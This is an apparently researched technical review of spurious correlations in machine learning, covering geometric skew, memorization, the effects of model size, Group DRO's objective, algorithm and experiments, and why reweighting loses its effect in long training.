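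When the spurious inputs were replaced with uninformative noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so size was harmful only in combination with the cue. The experiments then varied the share of common examples and the cue's relative informativeness, σ<sub>core</sub>²/σ<sub>cue</sub>². When common and rare examples were equally numerous, the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones, and size did more harm as the share of common examples grew. Small models outperformed large ones only when the informativeness ratio was at least 1. Raising this ratio further had little effect on small models, whereas raising the share of common examples harmed models of every size.

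Both results fit the explanation that a model relies on whichever feature requires less memorization. The success of subsampling fits too, because discarding common examples reduces the memorization that the core feature requires. The explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the cue. Sagawa and colleagues left open what happens when the core feature is accurate but more complex.

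### Geometric skew with a perfect core feature

One reason is an effect that Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. They showed that the widest-margin classifier can use the cue even when the core feature separates the classes perfectly.

For the handwritten-digit task described earlier, Nagarajan and colleagues represented the images with a large set of random features and computed the smallest weight vector that separates the two classes with a margin of 1. The vector's norm grew with the number of training images. They haven't proved why, but they suspect that larger datasets contain more unusual and difficult images.

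Separating the rare group alone therefore takes a smaller norm than separating the full dataset. Let **w**<sub>all</sub> be the smallest weight vector that separates all the data using core features only, and **w**<sub>min</sub> the smallest that separates just the rare group. A classifier can use **w**<sub>all</sub> and ignore the cue, or it can put some weight on the cue to separate the common examples and add a vector close to **w**<sub>min</sub> to separate the rest. If ‖**w**<sub>min</sub>‖ is much smaller than ‖**w**<sub>all</sub>‖, the second option has the smaller total norm.

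Their Theorem 1 turns the ratio *s* = ‖**w**<sub>min</sub>‖/‖**w**<sub>all</sub>‖ into bounds on the cue's weight, for a cue that takes the values ±1:

$$1-2\sqrt{s}\;\le\;w_{\text{cue}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{s}-1.$$

The upper bound is zero when *s* = 1, as in the four-point dataset described earlier, where the rare points are exactly as hard to separate as the common ones. As the rare group shrinks, *s* falls toward zero and the lower bound rises toward 1.

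Reversing the cue in a common example with a margin of exactly 1 lowers the margin by 2*w*<sub>cue</sub>, so the prediction changes if *w*<sub>cue</sub> exceeds ½. The lower bound guarantees this when *s* is below 1/16. Between 1/16 and 1, the theorem allows considerable reliance on the cue but doesn't guarantee it. At *s* = ¼, for example, it allows any weight from 0 to 3.

In the digit task, the widest-margin classifier's accuracy on test images with a reversed cue fell steadily as the cue agreed with the label more often in training, as the theorem suggests. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a stranger failure in a deep network trained to tell cats from dogs. Most training images had a blue tint and a few had a green one, but tint was uncorrelated with the label. When every test image was green, accuracy dropped by roughly 20 points or more. They trace this drop to a hidden correlation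 between the label and part of the difference between two color channels.

### Signs of memorization inside networks

A deep network lacks the separate noise features that a linear model can memorize with, so researchers have looked for memorization by removing parts of trained networks. You, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using a 50-layer image network trained on Waterbirds with average loss. For each group, they set to zero up to three of the neurons (here, channels) with the largest loss gradients. Training accuracy shifted by as much as 12 points in the rare groups, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and by at most 2.2 points in the common groups. Changing such neurons lowered training accuracy in the rare groups in nearly all their experiments but left test accuracy there fairly stable, as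 one would expect if the neurons stored particular pictures.

Memorization accounts for only part of this network's failure, though, because it had not fitted the rare groups in the first place:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

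Training and test accuracy differ by 12 to 13 points in the rare groups, but the accuracy gap between rare and common groups is already 28 to 50 points in training.

A simpler explanation for part of the neuron result is that rare examples may lie closer to the decision boundary, where any damage to the network flips more predictions. An experiment on CelebA in *FairDropout* (2025) helps separate this explanation from memorization. Predictions on rare-group examples changed after fewer neurons were removed, which fits either explanation. But removing the neurons most critical to rare-group examples lowered worst-group training accuracy less than removing those critical to other groups. Neurons that matter for one example but little for others in its group are better evidence of memorization.

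### Larger and pretrained models

The 2020 experiments used an image network of modest size and a logistic regression on fixed features. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of networks with average-loss training. Increasing network size did not raise worst-group error, whether the networks were pretrained or trained from random weights. This is compatible with the 2020 results, in which increasing size did harm only under upweighting. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18 percent lower than an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA.

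In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters, past zero training error where the networks could reach it. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy if the researchers balanced the labels in a way that suited the dataset. Otherwise, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving well beyond the size at which training error reached zero, so fitting every example does not by itself make a larger model worse. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are the cue for toxicity, worst-group accuracy declined slightly after that point. On MultiNLI, even the largest language model never fitted all the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose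 with size.

Part of the reason may be that real training stops long before reaching the solution the theory describes. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of fine-tuned image and language networks, which amounts to logistic regression on learned features. The classifier approached the widest-margin solution extremely slowly, and its margin predicted group accuracy poorly. Both theorems above concern the widest-margin classifier, so their numerical bounds may not describe such networks well.

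Research on models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters has mostly addressed a broader question than the 2020 experiments did, namely whether scale removes reliance on cues at all. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained to match images with text. Each model classified images by comparing them with written descriptions, without training on the task. The datasets included CelebA and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are misleading cues to the type of car.

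Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and performance was 0.68 for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. It was 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. But larger models often have better training data as well, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size:

| Effect of a larger model | Mean change | Improved | Worsened |
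|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

The UrbanCars mean combines large gains and large losses. In one pair of models, moving to the larger one cut worst-group accuracy from 76.8 to 31.2 percent, while in another it raised accuracy from 52.8 to 79.2 percent. The evidence that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The amount of training data was a better predictor than model size, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 25 points higher on UrbanCars than models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although the two averages cover different architectures.

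Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), stronger spurious correlations in the training data made models worse at recalling facts about people and at declining to answer about people absent from that data. This happened both in models with 100 million parameters and in models with a billion.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied much larger models. They used Tülu 3, an open model with versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. These examples contain accidental correlations. For instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" tends to precede answers that consist of code without any introduction. They inserted such features into new prompts and measured how much the model's behavior changed. All three versions had learned the correlations. The smallest version's behavior changed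 most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some of these effects and weakened others without eliminating them.

Murray and colleagues found comparable errors in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The training data of such models are not public, so the researchers could not trace the error to a particular correlation. They could test the cause directly with Tülu 3. In its training data, 93 percent of answers to one kind of two-part mathematics problem end with "I hope it is correct", and the model learned to use the phrase. When they trained on the same problems with the phrase removed, it never appeared. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, its frequency depended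 on the proportions.

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on cues that were absent from the fine-tuning data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, including leading ones at the time, on 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images. The models frequently followed the misleading cue. Fine-tuning on synthetic counterexamples improved accuracy on unseen patterns but somewhat lowered overall performance.

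## How does Group DRO work, and how much does it help?

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to minimize the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. Training requires a group label for every example, such as "waterbird on land", but the finished model can classify new pictures without one. Earlier studies had applied the method to changes in how common each label is and to data from several sources. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious cues in large neural networks and found large gains, but mostly when they kept the networks from fitting every training example.

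### The objective

Suppose there are *m* groups, and let *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ) be the expected loss in group *g* of a model with parameters θ. Future data may contain the groups in any proportions *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>m</sub>*, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such proportions a simplex, written Δ<sub>*m*</sub>. Group DRO looks for the parameters that do best under the least favorable proportions:

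$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

For any one model, the group losses are fixed numbers, so the sum is a linear function of the proportions. It reaches its maximum, the worst-group loss, when *q* puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, which is a corner, or vertex, of the simplex. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of *m* numbers, and the objective becomes

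$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta).$$

For example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 in one group and 2.0 in another. Its expected loss is 0.29 if 90% of the data come from the first group, and 1.05 if the groups are equally common. The expected loss is highest, at 2.0, when all the data come from the second group.

Changing the objective can change which feature a model should use. In the two-valued example described earlier, average-loss training favors the cue, while Group DRO favors the core feature because its worst-group error is a tenth of the cue's.

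Other versions of distributionally robust optimization consider every distribution within a set distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such a broad set can include implausible distributions, and that guarding against them makes a model too pessimistic. Group DRO considers only mixtures of known groups, so the proportions can change completely, but the examples within each group must remain of the same kind. For example, the objective covers a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land, but not one with birds on snow.

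### The algorithm

The most direct way to minimize a maximum is to find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that group. An earlier Group DRO algorithm selected groups in this way, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm gives every group a weight and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the mean loss *L<sub>g</sub>* of each group on a small batch of examples.
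2. Multiply each group's weight *q<sub>g</sub>* by exp(η<sub>*q*</sub>*L<sub>g</sub>*), where η<sub>*q*</sub> is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, with step size η<sub>θ</sub>.

In symbols, the two updates are

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q L_h(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\,\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

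For example, suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and the step size η<sub>*q*</sub> is 0.5. The first weight becomes 0.5 × *e*<sup>0.05</sup> ≈ 0.526 and the second becomes 0.5 × *e*<sup>1</sup> ≈ 1.359. Dividing both by their sum, 1.885, gives weights of about 0.28 and 0.72. The second group therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as the first in the gradient step that follows.

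If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would rise to 0.87 after another update and 0.95 after a third. In practice the gradient step usually lowers that group's loss, so the weights shift more slowly. They stop changing when the losses are equal, but they don't return to 0.5. If the weights start out equal, then after any number of steps

$$\ln\frac{q_2}{q_1}=\eta_q\sum_{t}\left(L_2^{(t)}-L_1^{(t)}\right),$$

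so they reflect the whole history of losses, and with a small step size a single unusual batch has little effect. At a step size of 0.01, the first update in the example would give weights of only 0.495 and 0.505.

Loss estimates for small groups are noisy. An ordinary batch of 128 Waterbirds pictures contains on average 1.5 waterbirds on land. The version Sagawa and colleagues analyze mathematically therefore picks a group at random, with equal probability, and then draws an example from it. The extra calculations lengthen each pass through the data by less than 5 percent. Recent papers still use this procedure as a baseline, including *AIA²* (2026), which updates the group weights from the losses in each batch.

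### The guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss under certain conditions. Let ε<sub>*T*</sub> be the gap between that best value and the worst-group loss of the average of the parameters over the first *T* steps. With suitable step sizes,

$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln m\right)}{T}}.$$

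Here *B*<sub>ℓ</sub> is an upper limit on the loss, *B*<sub>∇</sub> limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and *B*<sub>Θ</sub> limits the length of the parameter vector. The bound shrinks as *O*(1/√*T*), so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows with the number of groups. If all three limits equal 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps with four groups and about 85 million with 64. These are worst-case figures, so actual training may be much faster.

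The theorem requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no local minimum higher than its global one. Logistic regression on fixed features meets this condition, but a deep network doesn't, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the networks in the 2019 experiments. The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples. If the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the theorem bounds the worst-group loss on that set but not on new data.

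### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the pretrained language model BERT on MultiNLI. They trained each one in up to three ways:

- **Standard training** used the usual settings and ran for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
- **A strong penalty** on the sum of the squared parameters replaced the usual weak one. Its coefficient rose from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA.
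- **Early stopping** ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Training | Dataset | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, average-loss training | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
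| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With standard training, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Average-loss training and Group DRO had both reached at least 99 percent training accuracy in every group, partly by memorizing rare examples, so the group weights had little gradient left to multiply.

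Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points even with standard training. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting and don't explain the difference. The group weights may matter early in training, before the losses vanish, and the network may retain some of what it learned then.

One way regularization (here, the strong penalty or early stopping) helps Group DRO is by preventing the network from fitting every training example. The network then has to make errors somewhere, and the objective influences where. On CelebA with the strong penalty, average-loss training classified 95.7 percent of the training pictures correctly, but only 40.4 percent of those in the worst group. Group DRO classified 95.0 percent correctly overall and 93.4 percent in the worst group, a gain of 53 points in the worst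 group for a loss of less than one point on average.

Second, regularization makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy. With standard training on CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 100 percent in training to 41.1 percent on new pictures. With the strong penalty, it fell only from 93.4 to 86.7 percent.

The type of regularization matters too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, only early stopping improved worst-group accuracy. They also tried seven penalty strengths between 0.01 and 10, and all gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than no penalty.

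The table also shows that regularization alone can make average-loss training much worse in the rare groups. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 60.0 percent to 21.3 percent with the strong penalty and 6.7 percent with early stopping. Comparing the two methods under early stopping therefore exaggerates what Group DRO adds. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they searched over penalties and stopping times for each method and chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set:

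| Dataset | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, Group DRO | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | −3.5 points |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | −1.4 points |

The gains are 28, 41 and 11 points. On the two image datasets, the search for Group DRO settings also covered the group adjustment described below. Tuning on Waterbirds was easier than usual because the validation set had half of each kind of bird on each background. Sagawa and colleagues caution that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

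### The group adjustment

Even a strongly regularized model generalizes less well on groups with few training examples. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test pictures for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but 1.0 point for landbirds on land, the largest. So even if every group had the same training loss, their test losses would differ.

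Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here *L̂<sub>g</sub>* is the mean training loss in group *g*, *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training examples in the group, and *C* is a constant that researchers choose on validation data. The square root comes from statistical theory, in which bounds on the gap between training and test loss often shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. For Waterbirds, the best value was *C* = 2, which gives these adjustments:

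| Group | Training examples | Amount added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.27 |

The added amounts don't depend on the parameters, so they have no gradient. They affect training through the group weights, which now grow with the adjusted loss. If waterbirds on land and landbirds on land have the same training loss, the algorithm keeps shifting weight toward the waterbirds until their loss is about 0.23 lower than the landbirds'. In average-loss training, the added amounts would have no effect, because adding a constant to an average doesn't change which parameters minimize it.

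On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, cutting the error rate by more than a third. But average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent, so the average error rate nearly doubled. Landbirds on land make up 73 percent of the training data and receive the smallest adjustment, and a few extra errors among them outweigh a large improvement in a group of 56. With *C* = 4, the small groups did even better, but the large ones did worse.

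The adjustment made less difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.8 percent and average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 examples, so for any given *C* the amounts added to the groups are much closer together. The strong penalty had also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in every group.

### Which groups the method needs

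Group DRO can tolerate some errors in how researchers define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without using gender. They split the pictures into 64 groups by hair color, whether the person wore lipstick, and four attributes that were not the intended cue, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy, measured over the original four groups, was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when the method used gender and 37.8 percent for average-loss training.

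Lipstick works because it is closely related to gender. In experiments on four image and text datasets, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that an attribute that has little to do with the cue can make results worse. In their chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was a pacemaker. The cue agreed with the label in 95 percent of training images for one sex and 80 percent for the other, but in only half of the test images.

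Groups based on both the label and the cue, a pacemaker, separate the examples where the cue fails, so Group DRO can raise their weight. Grouping by sex does not separate them, even though a model trained on average loss was less accurate for one sex than for the other on data like the training set. The cue is reliable for both sexes. Even if Group DRO put all its weight on the sex for which the cue was weaker, the pacemaker would still agree with the label in 80 percent of cases.

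The results matched this reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy for each value of the second attribute, which was sex in the X-ray data, and reported the lower of the two. It was 70.5 percent with average-loss training. With Group DRO and resampling, it averaged 69.4 percent when they grouped examples by the second attribute and 77.9 percent when they grouped them by label and cue. Dividing the label-and-cue groups further made no significant difference. Performance declined once more than 10 percent of the examples had the wrong group label, but Group DRO still did better than average-loss training.

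### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use Group DRO as a reference for methods that need fewer group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several methods that don't use group labels for the training set, only for a smaller validation set. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, using data with equal group sizes. GSR also retrains the last layer but weights examples by their estimated influence on group performance. The paper's own method, also called ProME, divides the training data by how strongly the network supports the correct label, then retrains the last layer as DFR does.

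| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 71.7% | 83.9% |
| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |

Group DRO is no longer the most accurate method on these benchmarks, but most of the differences are small. ProME leads it by 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.4 on CelebA and 8.7 on CivilComments. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which introduced GSR, reports that the method outperforms Group DRO with fewer group labels. In the table above, it does so on Waterbirds and CivilComments but not on CelebA.

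Apart from ProME's, these results come from earlier papers with different training procedures. Sagawa and colleagues obtained the Group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA in 2019. The baselines also vary. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) quotes 63.3 percent for average-loss training on Waterbirds and 90.7 percent for Group DRO. Group DRO's apparent gain on this dataset is therefore 27 points in their comparison and 16.5 points in the one by Wang and colleagues.

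Group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings, while the newer methods DFR, GSR and ProME also fit the final classifier to it, which gives them more examples from the rare groups. This matters a lot when such examples are scarce. When Wang and colleagues fitted ProME's last layer to balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5 to 73.8 percent. On CelebA, whose rare group is larger, it fell by only 1.8 points. Some of the newer methods' advantage on Waterbirds may therefore come from the extra data.

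Group DRO does especially well on one benchmark where the cue almost never fails, a five-class version of Colored MNIST used by Garg and colleagues. Color matches the class in 99.5 percent of the training images, and the 20 groups with mismatched colors have about 13 examples each. They quote a worst-group accuracy of zero for average-loss training and 78.5 percent for Group DRO, the highest in their comparison. Group DRO brought almost no benefit on photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear mostly next to benign lesions. For images without a patch, the probability that a model trained with Group DRO ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one was 0.923, compared with 0.922 for average-loss training.

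Results outside image classification are mixed too. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) introduces DR-TFM, a method for adapting models pretrained on tables of data. Across five benchmarks, Group DRO with the true groups averaged 71.8 percent worst-group accuracy. DR-TFM averaged 73.7 percent with the true groups and 72.6 percent with groups it estimated itself.

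*STaR-DRO* (2026) tested standard group-robust training on extracting structured information from text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this training lowered the average group loss but also lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found. F1 fell by 2.1 points for broad categories and 1.4 points for finer ones. Lowering the loss in every group doesn't guarantee better answers when the loss is only a proxy for answer quality.

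Delzer and Bender (2026) report the hardest recent test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They ran all the methods themselves in nine settings, including cancer detection and CelebA. In eight of these, each rare group had only eight training examples and two validation examples. They trained a network on average loss, then applied each correction to it. Averaged over the nine settings, worst-group accuracy was 22 percent before correction, 36 percent after DFR and 48 percent after Group DRO.

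Two methods that draw on explanations of the network's decisions did better. RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to the cue inside the network, averaged 61 percent. CFKD, which generates altered images and has a teacher model label them, averaged 63 percent. The comparison favors CFKD in one respect, since its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data. DFR lacked the separate retraining data that its inventors recommend. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, and sometimes more than a thousand, but on such small datasets no run took longer than two hours.

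With two validation examples per rare group, it was also hard to tell when to stop training. In one setting, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8 percent with the correct group labels and 40.8 percent with automatically generated labels, which were often wrong for the rare groups. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation sets.

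## Is it enough to upweight, resample or discard data?

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. Simpler methods fix the balance in advance by giving rare groups more weight, drawing their examples more often or discarding examples from the common groups. On several benchmarks, these methods score within a few points of Group DRO. Weighting works much worse when the model can fit every training example, but discarding data still works.

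### Equal influence and equal loss

The usual weight for an example is the inverse of its group's share of the training data, *n*/*n<sub>g</sub>*. The weighted average loss is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n}{n_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_g L_g(\theta),$$

so every group has the same influence, whatever its size. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Drawing examples from every group with equal probability has the same effect on average, and Sagawa and colleagues implemented upweighting this way in 2019.

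Equal group weights remove the correlation between cue and label. In the two-valued example described earlier, the cue is then wrong in half the weighted data, and the best predictor ignores it. But equal influence doesn't guarantee equal loss, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and two groups have the losses

$$L_1(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad L_2(\theta)=4(1-\theta)^2.$$

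With equal weights the best choice is θ = 0.8, which gives losses of 0.64 and 0.16. The lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.44, at θ = 2/3, where the two losses are equal.

Sagawa and colleagues also included upweighting in the tuned comparison of average-loss training and Group DRO described earlier:

| Worst-group accuracy | Average-loss training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
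| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved most of Group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO still led by 3.4 and 5.6 points, but these leads are only about 2 and 1.5 times their standard errors. On MultiNLI, Group DRO led by 12.9 points, about six times the standard error, and upweighting did slightly worse than average-loss training. Upweighting also lowered average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points on all three datasets.

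The group sizes in MultiNLI help explain the failure. Hypotheses with a negation word make up 7.1 percent of the data but fill three of the six groups, so they receive half the total weight. An entailment with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasized the rare group, which the model fitted at the expense of the others. (They write of "extremely low training accuracy" in that group, apparently a slip for low training loss.)

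### Can fixed weights match Group DRO?

In the two-group example, weighting the groups can give the same solution as minimizing the worst-group loss. If the first group gets a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = 2/3, where the worst-group loss is also lowest. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist if the loss is a continuous, convex function of the parameters and the allowed parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set.

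Even with this proof, finding the right weights requires solving the worst-group problem itself. The weights depend on how hard each group is to fit, which can't be determined from group sizes.

If the loss is not convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two equally common data points and a single parameter between 0 and 1. The best compromise, θ\*, has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Two other values, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, each fit one point well but have a loss of 1.0 on the other.

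Suppose, for illustration, that the loss on the well-fitted point is 0.1 and that θ\* has a loss of 0.6 on both points. If the first point has weight *w*, the weighted losses are

$$\theta_1:\;0.1w+(1-w),\qquad \theta_2:\;w+0.1(1-w),\qquad \theta^*:\;0.6.$$

The smaller of the weighted losses for θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> is never above 0.55, so for every choice of weights one of them has a lower weighted loss than the compromise, and its worst-case loss is 1.0. This can't happen with a convex loss, because the setting halfway between θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> would have a loss of at most 0.55 on both points.

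Deep networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no fixed weights on the training data that give the Group DRO solution. The counterexample doesn't show how often this matters, and the results on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that simple weights can come close.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Weights matter only while a model has to trade errors in one group against errors in another. Once it classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce all the losses toward zero together by making its predictions more confident.

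The exponential loss shows what happens to the weights. If an example has margin *m* and weight *v*, its weighted loss is

$$v\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln v)}.$$

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 62, or about 4.1. This change is large when margins are around 5 but small when they are around 100. As training continues, the margins keep growing while the 4.1 stays fixed, so the weight has less and less influence on the direction of the classifier. Weighted and unweighted training both approach the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on the positions of the training examples but not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

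*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) had already reported this in ordinary networks. Byrd and Lipton trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted the two classes at 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights. They trained nine runs at each ratio and took the majority vote as that ratio's label for each test image. On average, 82 percent of the ratios agreed on an image, compared with 78 percent of runs that differed only in their random starting point.

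The effect took a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

A penalty on the squared parameters preserved some of the weights' influence, probably because it kept margins from growing without limit. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some, though Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. These experiments weighted whole classes rather than groups defined by a spurious cue, but the argument about margins applies to both.

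*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), extends the theory to weights that change during training, so it also covers Group DRO. The theorems assume a small learning rate, more parameters than training examples, and linearly independent inputs (or, for networks, linearly independent initial gradients). Most also assume that the weights settle at positive values.

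| Loss | Model | Outcome of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Linear | Same parameters as average-loss training |
| Squared | Very wide network | Nearly the same predictions, with a gap that shrinks as width grows |
| Logistic | Linear | Same direction as the maximum-margin classifier |
| Logistic | Very wide network with a weak penalty | Same label as a maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's margin is large enough |

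The first row holds because, with the squared loss, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but the total change is always a linear combination of the same inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Training from the same starting point therefore reaches the same parameters under any weighting that brings the training error to zero.

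Regularization helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. For very wide networks with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalized model reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of a model trained on average loss without the penalty by at most order √ε. Making the training loss 100 times smaller therefore makes this bound ten times smaller.

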